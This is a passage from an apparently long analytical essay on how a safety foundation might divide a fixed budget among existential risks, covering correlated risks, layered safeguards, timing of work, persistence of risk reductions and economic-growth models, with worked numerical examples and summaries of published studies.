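Moving a little money from a funded programme to one with a higher marginal proportional gain raises S. At the best division, all funded programmes have the same marginal proportional gain, and no unfunded programme has a higher one. The waterline was a special case, since with constant returns the gain is 1/(cᵢ + vᵢ), so programmes at the same level have the same gain. The essay *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* likewise shows that if policymakers with a fixed budget and diminishing returns give some money to every risk, the marginal benefit of a dollar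 must be the same for all of them.

The best use of the next dollar depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose the three risks and the effect of the first dollar on each stay the same, but every further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. At the old split, the marginal proportional gains are then 0.44 for the pandemic, 0.47 for war and 0.50 for the eruption, so the eruption becomes the best use of the next dollar instead of the worst. The gains are equal when about 0.564 of the budget goes to the pandemic, 0.381 to war and 0.055 to the eruption.

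| Split (pandemic, war, eruption) | S with constant returns | S with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the pandemic | 0.240 | 0.208 |
| Equal shares | 0.236 | 0.221 |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.2535 | 0.228 |
| 0.564, 0.381, 0.055 | 0.252 | 0.229 |

Concentrating the money does worse under diminishing returns, and equal shares now beat putting everything on the pandemic. Dividing the money equally also gives up only 0.8 percentage points of survival, compared with 1.7 under constant returns. I doubt most boards know their return curves well enough to tell the last two rows of the table apart.

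The rule finds the best division only when returns diminish throughout. If the first few million achieve little and the next few achieve a lot, equal marginal gains can occur at the worst division. A programme that the board must fund completely or not at all may have no marginal gain to equalise; a later section covers such programmes.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a rival rule. When risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable, he would divide money in proportion to how much each risk contributes to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he hardly tries to estimate tractability, although he admits it is a key parameter. For small risks, his rule is exactly right if each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of its original probability. With constant returns, it can be far from the best split.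 If all three risks in the example had an addressability of 0.40, the best shares would be about 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, while dividing in proportion to the three probabilities of catastrophe would give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

### Correlated risks

Everything so far assumes that the risks are independent. If we have a 90% chance of avoiding one catastrophe and an 80% chance of avoiding another, and the two are independent, then S, the chance of avoiding both, is 72%. If the two never happen in the same future, S is 70%, because their probabilities of 10% and 20% add up to a 30% chance of catastrophe. If they overlap as much as possible, S is 80%, because the less likely catastrophe happens only in futures where the more likely one also happens.

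The overlap between the catastrophes changes how much each percentage point of protection adds to S. With no overlap, a point of protection against either catastrophe adds a full point, so the board can add the gains together. If the catastrophes are independent, a point against the more likely one adds 0.9 and a point against the less likely one adds 0.8. With complete overlap, work on the less likely catastrophe adds nothing, because the other catastrophe destroys every future that this work saves. Positive correlation therefore strengthens the case for working on the more likely catastrophe.

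Risks usually overlap because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war. In peacetime, the world has a 95% chance of avoiding a pandemic catastrophe and the same chance of avoiding an accidental nuclear launch. In wartime, each chance falls to 50%. Averaged over war and peace, each is 86%. Treating the two risks as independent would give a 74% chance of avoiding both (86% × 86%), but the true chance is 77.2%.

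One pandemic programme adds 5 points to pandemic survival in peacetime, and another adds 20 points in wartime. The peacetime programme raises S by 3.8 points and the wartime programme by only 2.0, although a pandemic specialist would rate them equally because each raises average pandemic survival from 86% to 90%. The wartime programme raises S by less because an accidental launch ends the world anyway in half of the wartime futures where it prevents a pandemic catastrophe.

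The board could also try to make the war itself less likely. Cutting its probability from 20% to 15% raises S by about 3.3 points, although the average chance of surviving either risk rises by only 2.25 points. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use the term *risk factors* for conditions like this, which may not threaten extinction themselves but weaken the defences against things that do. They say it is an open question whether the next dollar does more against a risk factor or a specific risk.

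### How people divide the money

Elga and his co-authors also tested whether people find the best split unaided. Participants played the executive director of an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided its budget among three projects to minimise the chance that any of three independent disasters would happen. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce it. The researchers generated 120 of these problems, with best answers that covered the whole range of possible divisions, and gave each participant six.

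The analysis covers 2,072 people in the United States who passed an attention check, 783 of them in the first experiment. Participants divided the money too evenly. The paper measures evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one project gets everything, 0.66 for the split of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and about 1.10 when three projects get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of that gap may be an artefact of averaging, since the paper describes the bias in terms of mean allocations, which can be even when each person favours a different project.

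Participants also responded too weakly to low chances of survival. The researchers fitted a simple rule in which people weigh survival and addressability separately instead of taking their ratio. The fitted weight on survival was 0.97, about a quarter of the 3.63 needed to match the optimal answers. The weight on addressability was 2.39, about four-fifths of the 2.98 needed. The fitted rule predicted average answers better than the optimal formula did, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.74.

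People may have found the ratio hard to calculate. A second experiment gave new participants the same 120 problems but described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. One version, with 797 people in the analysis, showed only those chances. Another, with 492, also showed the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance. Ranking the projects by that factor, 1 + B/cᵢ, is the same as ranking them by complacency, so the display gave these participants the correct order.

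Changing the framing did not help. The correlation with the best allocations was 0.52 in both versions, lower than in the first experiment. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others. The paper's comparison of mean allocations between versions (p = 1.00) is uninformative, because the three shares in every problem add up to one and their mean is therefore always a third. The lower correlation is better evidence, as is a regression that accounts for this constraint and also finds no significant effect of framing.

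The paper recommends that advisers offer decision-makers several complete allocations, each labelled with its estimated effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. Its experiments did not test this, but *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) tested something close to it. Participants could win a bonus only if two independent events both happened, and could do a tedious typing task to raise the chance of one of them. The improvements offered were equivalent in their effect on the overall chance. For example, raising a 20% chance to 25% and raising a 40% chance to 50% both bring the overall chance from 8% to 10%. Participants accepted 59% of the offers to improve the less likely event and 49% of those to improve the more likely one.

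The preference persisted, at about 5 points, in a further experiment where people saw the overall chance beside each improvement. It disappeared when people chose between two complete lotteries. In that experiment, 64% of those choosing an improvement favoured the less likely event, but only 50% of those choosing between equivalent lotteries did. This supports the advice to compare whole allocations, and suggests that adding an overall figure to each proposal would not be enough.

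The two papers report opposite mistakes, though. Elga's participants neglected the risks with the lowest survival, while those in the other study focused on the weakest link even when improving the stronger one would have helped more. The tasks might explain the difference, since dividing a sum among three projects invites equal shares, while choosing one of two things to fix draws attention to the worse one. Lewis and colleagues also found signs of the opposite bias among the less attentive participants they had excluded. It seems well supported that people handle products of probabilities badly, but I'm much less confident in any claim about which way a particular board will err.

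Elga and his co-authors studied laypeople, and they say someone should repeat the work with policymakers before making stronger recommendations. They do not know why people settled on these habits, and other ways of presenting the projects might work better. A concrete story or a difference in timing between the risks could also change the answers. They also note that real returns usually diminish, which makes spreading money evenly look less foolish. Doing so was a mistake in the experiment, which stated that returns were constant, but outside the laboratory it would often do less harm.

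### When the risks are small

When Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Vasco noted that its example was bleak, with three disasters whose probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57% leave a 0.08% chance of survival. Vasco thinks near-term human extinction is very unlikely, and when every risk is small, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly the sum of the separate risks. A board could then add up the reductions in risk and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend its whole budget where each dollar reduces risk the most. Vasco considers risks of 10% small enough for this.

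Elga largely agreed. He compared two risks, one that the world has a 90% chance of surviving and one with a 99% chance. The same small improvement in the chance of survival is worth 10% more on the more dangerous risk (0.99 ÷ 0.90). If that risk had an 80% chance of survival instead, the improvement would be worth about 24% more. He called the difference modest for survival chances above 90%.

These two chances also limit how much a board can lose by adding instead of multiplying. Suppose a grant could raise either the 90% chance by 0.80 percentage points or the 99% chance by 0.85. A board that adds would choose the 0.85-point improvement, but multiplying shows that this raises S by 0.77 points, while improving the more dangerous risk would raise it by 0.79. The board would lose about 3% of the available gain. For small grants and these two chances, the loss can never exceed about 9%, because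 adding leads to the wrong choice only when the two improvements are close in size. With chances of 4% and 40%, the limit is 90%.

So the objection depends on how large the risks are. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives Ord's 2020 estimate of existential catastrophe this century as 1 in 6, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses his figure of about 1 in 10 for AI. On those numbers, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth at most 11% more than cutting any other risk by one point. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about what a grant to either would achieve, so Vasco is right for practical purposes if Ord's figures are roughly right, though someone who puts one risk at 50% should still multiply.

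Having many risks doesn't necessarily make adding rank grants incorrectly. A world with twenty independent 10% risks has only a 12% chance of surviving them all, and a point of protection against any one of them raises S by only about 0.14 points. Adding would badly exaggerate that gain, but it would do so equally for all twenty risks, so the ranking would still be correct.

The finding about evenness still holds despite the objection. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 95%, and the whole budget could add 4 percentage points to the first or 3 to the second. The complacencies are 22.5 and about 31.7 budgets. This gap is large enough that the formula, like Vasco's rule, puts the whole budget on the first risk. Doing so raises S by 3.80 percentage points, while splitting the money equally raises it by 3.28 and wastes about 14% of the possible gain.

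### Safeguards against one catastrophe

So far each risk has had a single chance of survival. In practice several safeguards may stand between a danger and the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover if it does. If c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is

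p = c × g × e

Suppose there are two layers, prevention and response. If prevention misses 20 of every 100 dangerous pathogens and the response fails to contain half of those, the failure rates are 0.2 and 0.5, and the risk of catastrophe per pathogen is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Cutting prevention's failure rate by 0.1 lowers the risk to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Cutting the response's failure rate by the same amount lowers it only to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The same cut therefore helps more when it is made to the safeguard that already works better, whereas with separate risks, a reduction of one percentage point helped most where survival was least likely.

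Stopping a pathogen through prevention makes a difference only if the response would have missed it, which is true of half the additional pathogens stopped. Improving the response helps only with the fifth of pathogens that prevention misses.

Constant returns also favour putting all the money on one layer. Dividing the cut of 0.1 equally leaves 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.0675, which is worse than cutting prevention's failures alone. Each reduction in prevention's failure rate leaves fewer pathogens for the response to stop, which makes further spending on the response less useful without making further spending on prevention less useful. By this reasoning, the board should double its spending on prevention, reach a failure rate of zero and abandon the response. No real safeguard has a failure rate of zero, which suggests that constant returns are the wrong assumption here.

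Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suggest asking which failure rate the money can halve the most times, since halving any one of them halves the whole risk. A rate close to 100% is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend funding all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

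Diminishing returns justify splitting the budget between prevention and response only if each successive halving of a layer's failure rate costs more than the last. If every halving costs $2 million for prevention and $3 million for the response, the board should put everything on prevention, even though each million removes less risk than the one before. Suppose instead that successive halvings cost $2 million, $4 million and $8 million for prevention, and $3 million, $6 million and $12 million for the response. A board with $2 million should still spend it all on prevention. A board with $9 million can afford two halvings of prevention's failure rate and one of the response's, which reduces the risk from 0.10 to 0.0125. Achieving the same reduction through prevention alone would cost $14 million. This fits the paper's qualification that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total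 budget is fairly large.

A board facing several risks, each with several layers of safeguards, has to multiply the failure rates within each risk, subtract each product from one to get the chance of surviving that risk, and multiply those chances together to get S. If the world also has a 95% chance of avoiding an accidental launch, S starts at 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). Cutting prevention's failure rate by 0.1 raises S to 90.25%, while the same cut to the response's failure rate raises it to 87.4%.

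### Safeguards that fail together

The formula for layers does not require them to be independent, because g and e are the failure rates for dangers that have got through the earlier layers. But halving c halves the risk only if g and e stay the same, and they may change.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 pathogens that get past prevention are ordinary and 10 were engineered to evade detection. The response stops 9 of the ordinary ones but only 1 of the engineered ones, so its failure rate is still 0.5. The board then pays for better prevention, which catches all 10 ordinary pathogens but none of the engineered ones. Prevention's failure rate halves to 0.1, but the response now faces only engineered pathogens and fails against 9 in 10. The risk therefore falls from 0.10 to 0.09, not to 0.05. Spending the money on cutting the response's failure rate from 0.5 to 0.4 would have reduced the risk more,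 to 0.08.

An outside event can also disable several safeguards at once. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to the one where they collided that it could not take the usual precaution of separating taxiing and take-off routes.

Suppose that some such event disables both prevention and response 5% of the time, and that their failures are otherwise independent. The overall failure rates are still 0.2 and 0.5, so a board that measured each layer separately and multiplied the rates would still report a risk of 0.10, but the true risk is about 0.121. Cutting prevention's other failures by 0.1 now lowers the risk to about 0.074 instead of 0.05, and cutting the response's by the same amount lowers it to about 0.105 instead of 0.08.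 Prevention remains the better choice, but eliminating all its other failures would still leave a risk of 0.05.

The board can get below that floor only by addressing the shared cause or adding a safeguard that does not depend on it. Eliminating the event that disables both layers would lower the risk by about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 for cutting prevention's other failures by 5 points. The board would miss this option if it evaluated prevention and response separately, because the shared event would appear as a small part of each layer's failures.

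## Protection now against capacity later

The foundation's transfer of money from detection to launch safety stopped looking worthwhile once the detection programme closed its training scheme, because the lost capacity cancelled the gain. A board faces the same trade-off whenever it chooses between reducing danger now and building the capacity to reduce it later.

Training an epidemiologist today helps against a pandemic in fifteen years only if the world survives until then, she qualifies before the pandemic starts, she still works in the field, and her knowledge is still useful. Protection acts sooner, but preventing a catastrophe this decade adds little to long-run survival if another is likely in the next.

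### A model with two periods

Let x be the money spent on protection and y the money spent on capacity, with x + y = B. Protection determines p(x), the chance of surviving the present period. Capacity determines L(y), the chance of surviving the later period once the world has reached it. Then

S = p(x) × L(y)

The world has to survive both periods, just as it has to survive both a pandemic and a war, so the rule for dividing money among separate risks applies here too. Write p′ and L′ for the gains from one more unit of money on each side. Moving a little money from capacity to protection raises S when p′/p is greater than L′/L, so at the best split one more unit would raise present and later survival by the same proportion:

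p′/p = L′/L

If one side would still gain proportionally more when it already has the whole budget, it should keep the whole budget.

Suppose the board has 10 units and spends x of them on protection. Present survival is 0.80 + 0.01x. Later survival is 0.70, plus 0.02 for each unit of capacity if the capacity arrives in time, which has probability q. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

S = (0.80 + 0.01x) × (0.70 + 0.02q(10 − x))

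If all the money goes to capacity, the first unit moved to protection would raise present survival by a fraction 0.01/0.80, while the last unit of capacity raises later survival by a fraction 0.02q/(0.70 + 0.20q). These are equal when q is 0.5, and above that the board should spend nothing on protection. If all the money goes to protection, the last unit of protection raises present survival by 0.01/0.90, while the first unit moved to capacity would raise later survival by 0.02q/0.70. These are equal when q is 7/18, or about 0.39, and below that the board should spend nothing on capacity. Between these two values of q, the best amount to spend on protection is 17.5/q − 35 units.

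| Chance that capacity arrives in time (q) | Best amount on protection | S with the best split | S with all on protection | S with all on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 72.0% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| 0.45 | 3.9 | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.40 | 8.75 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 60.8% |

Getting the split exactly right hardly matters here, because dividing the money never raises S by more than about 0.22 points above the better of the two extremes. Choosing the wrong extreme can lower S by much more. If capacity is certain to arrive in time, a board that spends everything on protection loses 9 points, and if it is certain to arrive too late, a board that spends everything on capacity loses 7.

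S increases linearly with q, so a board that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 should act as if it were 0.5. Uncertainty about q is therefore not a reason to split the money either.

Decay in capacity has the same effect as a lower q. Suppose capacity has an 80% chance of being ready in time but loses 5% of its usefulness every year, as people change jobs and methods go out of date. If the danger comes five years after the capacity is ready, 77% of its usefulness remains and the effective q is 0.62, so all 10 units should still go to capacity. After ten years the effective q is 0.48, and protection should get about 1.5 of the 10 units. After fifteen years it is 0.37, and protection should get all 10.

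### When the danger might come early

The board can estimate how long it takes to train an epidemiologist, but q also depends on when the danger comes. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about the date favours working earlier and on risks that might come early. Many other people will have time to work on a danger fifty years away, probably in a richer world. A danger ten years away will receive far less work in total, and because returns diminish, an extra year of work on it makes more difference.

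His main example is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level general ability. He compares safety work done in case it arrives by 2035 with safety work done in case it arrives in the five decades after that. To estimate how fast returns diminish, he assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within several orders of magnitude. Each doubling of effort is then about equally likely to solve it, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort. If the problem will have received r units of work by the time people need the answer, one more unit raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/r.

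The value of a unit of work on the early scenario, divided by the value of a unit on the late one, is then

(a₁/a₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

where 1 marks the early scenario and 2 the late one, a is the probability of the scenario, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. Work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable even though the scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

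This assumes that today's work has no effect on how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt doubts. He therefore tries the opposite extreme, in which adding 1% to all the work done so far on a problem keeps the total 1% higher for ever. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the danger comes, so future work drops out of the formula and the amount of work needed to add 1% to each problem today matters instead. The median estimate was that the late scenario had already received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio of early to late value is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the late scenario is then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

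Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere in between, and his firmest conclusion is that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. The inputs are too uncertain to conclude much more. Five people estimated how much more total work the late scenario would receive, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Across that range, the result of the first calculation goes from 0.46 to 9.9. He also warns that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of total effort instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the advantage of early-scenario work would almost vanish.

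The probabilities are also more than ten years old. If the other medians are unchanged, the first calculation favours the early scenario when it is at least a fifteenth as likely as the late one. The second favours it only when it is at least a third as likely, and above that ratio the two calculations agree.

Cotton-Barratt suspects that people neglect early scenarios for a less respectable reason, the fear of embarrassment. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely early danger will probably look foolish afterwards.

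### Which work to do early

A year earlier, Ord (2014) had given nearly the opposite advice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He recommended spending more of the next decade on building up the field and leaving more of the research on specific risks to later decades. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Researchers can see better what to work on when the danger is closer. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk was more serious, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway.

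Some kinds of work are worth more when done early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has trained a generation of the wrong specialists. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. The benefits of bringing in more workers or money can grow for years, and Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Research that must proceed in stages also needs an early start, but he is least sure how much this matters. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction has ten times as much value.

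Ord's discount for nearsightedness applies to early work on distant risks. Nearsightedness is a weak objection to protecting against present dangers, because we can see those fairly well. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, on the EA Forum, uses the same premise to argue for focusing on near-term risks.

Cotton-Barratt's figures provide a rough test of Ord's advice. Suppose a grant can pay for either one unit of direct work on the early scenario or training that produces M units of work on the late one. The trainees will work when they can see the problem clearly, so we can leave out the relevance term. With the median estimates, the break-even point is 0.22 × 10, so training is the better choice if M is more than about 2.2. Ord's tenfold return is well above that. He expects money in a bank or the stock market to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, which is just below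 it.

Building capacity first therefore looked right on the 2015 numbers, as long as the capacity did multiply. But the result depends heavily on the odds of the early and late scenarios. If they were equally likely, M would have to exceed 10, and Ord's tenfold return would only break even. The test also slightly understates the value of training, because it assumes that no trainees would be ready in time for the early scenario.

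In the two-period model, a better multiplier raises the 0.02 that each unit of capacity adds, and an earlier danger lowers q. The split depends only on the product of that gain and q. If each unit of capacity added 0.04, the board should put everything into capacity once q reached 0.25.

Commenters on Ord's article defended early direct work on other grounds. One pointed out that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk. The commenter also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning cannot. Ord had already accepted part of this, since he allows early research that helps with recruitment or shows whether a risk is credible. A single grant from a board therefore often provides both protection and capacity. For example, running a detection network trains epidemiologists, and if the board closed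 the network to pay for a training college, the college might have nowhere to send its students.

Another commenter argued that doing the easy work early gives no advantage, because it leaves harder work for whoever comes next. This is correct if both people finish before the danger arrives. But it does not refute Cotton-Barratt's argument, which depends on the total work done before an early danger, and that total is small whoever does the easy part.

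Both authors end up recommending a mixture. Cotton-Barratt suggests a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, and Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, a later essay on AI, argues that uncertainty about dates should affect how people divide the work between them even more than what each person does. (An AI laboratory faces a similar question when it decides how early to spend its computing power on safety, which is a matter for the next section.)

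### How long a reduction lasts

Protection can wear off too. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán calls the length of time an action keeps risk lower its *persistence*. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a space shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

Whether a transfer raises or lowers S can depend on how long the improvement it funds lasts. In the foundation's example, launch safety's extra money raised the chance of avoiding an accidental launch over ten years from 0.90 to 0.92, while detection's chance fell from 0.80 to 0.79. Suppose detection keeps its training scheme, so later survival stays at 0.95. If the improvement in launch safety lasts the whole decade, S rises from 0.684 to 0.690. If it wears off after five years, the ten-year chance of avoiding a launch rises only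 to about 0.91, and S falls to 0.683. If it lasts into the second decade and raises later survival to 0.96, S rises to 0.698.

Muñoz Morán's model works year by year and measures value in years of a world like today's. In one example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. An action that halves the risk for the first five years is then worth about 28.6 years. The report also calculates what it is worth to remove a ten-thousandth of the annual risk for different lengths of time. These are its results, converted into days, for a world where risk stays constant and one where it drops after a dangerous period:

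| Years the reduction lasts | Value if risk stays constant (days) | Value if risk later drops (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 32 |
| 500 | 11 | 76 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 114 |

The value of a risk reduction rises almost in proportion to how long it lasts, up to 50 years. After that it rises more slowly, because the world may no longer exist, or it has less risk left to remove. Muñoz Morán suspects that few reductions last more than 50 years, since politics and technology change.

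Somebody else might also have done the same thing a little later. Muñoz Morán imagines an action that lowers risk for ten years, when another person would have taken the same action in the fifth year, and asks how to measure its persistence. If the other person now does nothing, the world gains four years of lower risk at the start and loses four at the end. A board that records a gain of ten years has left out the action that the other person would have taken.

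Claims about very large benefits often assume persistence without mentioning it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes *period risk*, such as the chance of catastrophe in one century, from *cumulative risk*, the chance that it happens at any time over a long future. With a constant period risk r over N centuries, cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

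Thorstad responds to a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more people over the next billion years. Thorstad argues that this reduction sounds tiny only because it is a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

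The amount by which a grant improves the chance of survival depends on how long its effect lasts and how high the risk is in later centuries. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% in each of the next ten centuries, so the world's chance of surviving them all is 10.7%. A programme that cuts the risk to 19% in this century alone raises that chance by 0.13 points. If the cut lasts for all ten centuries, the gain is 1.42 points. If the cut lasts only for this century but the risk in each of the other nine is 1% instead of 20%, the gain is 0.91 points.

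The last case shows the effect of *background risk*, the risk that a programme does not reduce. Thorstad redoes a calculation from a study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion effort that would remove 1% of the biological risk to humanity. In one of the study's estimates, that risk is 0.014% a century and each year of life saved costs $18. Thorstad assumes the same effort and population but adds the other risks to humanity.

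| How long the reduction lasts | Cost per life-year if total risk is 20% a century | Cost per life-year if total risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| In every century | $7,100 | $18 |
| In this century only | $35,000 | $1,800 |

He takes about $100 per life-year as the benchmark for the best global health charities. Only one of the four figures beats it.

This is a serious objection to moving money from global health into safety, but it has much less force within a fixed safety budget. A further danger that no programme can affect, if it is independent of the others, multiplies S by the same factor under every allocation. If that factor is one half, the gains from detection and launch safety are both halved, and their order stays the same. Differences in persistence can change the order, because two programmes in the same budget can have very different lifetimes.

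Background risk does affect the choice between protection and capacity if the board cares about more than S. S excludes outcomes in which the world survives the present period but not the later one, and a board might reasonably value those extra years. Suppose it values each period equally and maximises the expected number of periods that the world survives, p × (1 + L). With the numbers of the worked example, all the money should then go to protection unless q is above about 0.94, whereas maximising S puts it all into capacity once q reaches 0.5. The more dangerous the later period looks, the more this measure favours protection. A board should decide whether to maximise S or the expected number of periods before it argues about q.

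Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, uses this kind of count over an endless series of centuries. If each century is worth v and carries the same risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, however high the risk is. Halving it is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If safety work is instead measured by the percentage points of risk it removes, high risk is a reason for pessimism about it. Cutting this century's risk by one point adds 5 expected years when every century carries a 20% risk, and 50 when every century carries 2%.

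The result is very different if risk is high now but will soon be low, a scenario known as the *time of perils*. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 1,000 years instead of 5. Thorstad considers the time of perils poorly supported, and complains that people mostly assert it without much defence. The best-developed defence comes from economics.

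### Economic growth as capacity

Growth is capacity in the broadest sense. It gives later generations more wealth and better technology to protect themselves with, but it also gives them more dangerous things to protect themselves from. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, followed by a 2020 version, models the balance. The *hazard* is the rate at which catastrophe happens per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. In his model it is proportional to

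Cᵋ / Hᵝ

where C is total consumption and H is total safety effort. If both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2 to the power ε − β. With his illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.3, it rises by about 7%.

When ε is larger than β, a society that always spends the same share of its income on safety will eventually suffer a catastrophe, because the hazard keeps rising as the economy grows. But people have a reason to raise the share as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives while staying alive becomes more valuable. Economists use γ to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when γ is 1, and reduces it by more than half when γ is greater than 1. Aschenbrenner finds that if γ is above 1 and ε is not too far above β, the best policy moves workers and scientists into safety fast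 enough for the hazard to rise, peak and then fall towards zero. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely. This result holds even if people discount the future heavily.

If ε is so much larger than β that (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of research productivity, no policy works. Other economists put that measure between 0.5 and 2. If it is 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β slightly under 0.5 would be enough. Aschenbrenner calls this hopeless case surprisingly possible, but sets it aside, partly because safety work would make no difference in it.

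Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a simpler argument for speed. Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of surviving for ever is

S = e⁻ˣ

where X, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard added up over all future time. Growing faster means spending less time at each level, so X falls. If the world has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year, and the stage lasts 50 years, it adds 0.10 to X. Growing 10% faster shortens the stage to about 45 years and adds only 0.091. The hazard may well be higher next year than it would have been, because the dangerous stage begins sooner, but the world is also out of it sooner.

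This works only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero quickly enough. If the hazard levels off above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary burst of growth only changes when it happens. Catastrophe is also certain if growth stops at a dangerous level, because the hazard then stays where it is for ever.

In the fuller model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety, and a planner chooses how much to give up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that the planner's best policy gives a positive chance of surviving for ever if and only if γ is greater than 1. The planner balances the gain from a proportional rise in consumption against the hazard times the value of the whole future. When γ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling while the gain from more consumption keeps shrinking,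 so the hazard must shrink too. When γ equals 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so its total over all time is infinite. Most studies of how people work and invest estimate γ to be above 1, and the paper uses 1.5.

Faster growth therefore raises the chance of long-run survival if the hazard is already on course to fall quickly enough and safety speeds up along with danger. The second condition fails in an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. If technology grows slowly, the total hazard is finite and the world may survive, but speeding up technology alone can make the total infinite and survival impossible. Paying for faster research in general could therefore raise or lower the chance of survival, depending on which kind of research speeds up most.

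The argument also weakens if the danger comes from developing a technology instead of from having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth raises the total unless policy changes in response. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is more cautious in their 2025 version. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, because stopping is not safe when dangerous technology already exists, but growth above that rate trades safety for consumption.

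This argument depends on somebody using the new wealth for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an economy run by advanced AI in which nobody does and faster growth raises the hazard. They assume this, so their result is more a warning about what the other model requires than evidence against it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's model, gave a reason to take the warning seriously. Countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. They face this problem because no single planner acts for all of them.

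Even if the theory is right, growth is an expensive way for a safety foundation to raise the chance of survival. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1% a year and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in all the world's technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-year advance would raise it by less than 0.07 points, which a safety programme could match by cutting the hazard by a tenth for ten years. The foundation's $10 million could not bring the world's technology forward by an hour, so if it wants to build capacity, it will do better to train epidemiologists.

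## Moving computing power into safety research at an AI laboratory

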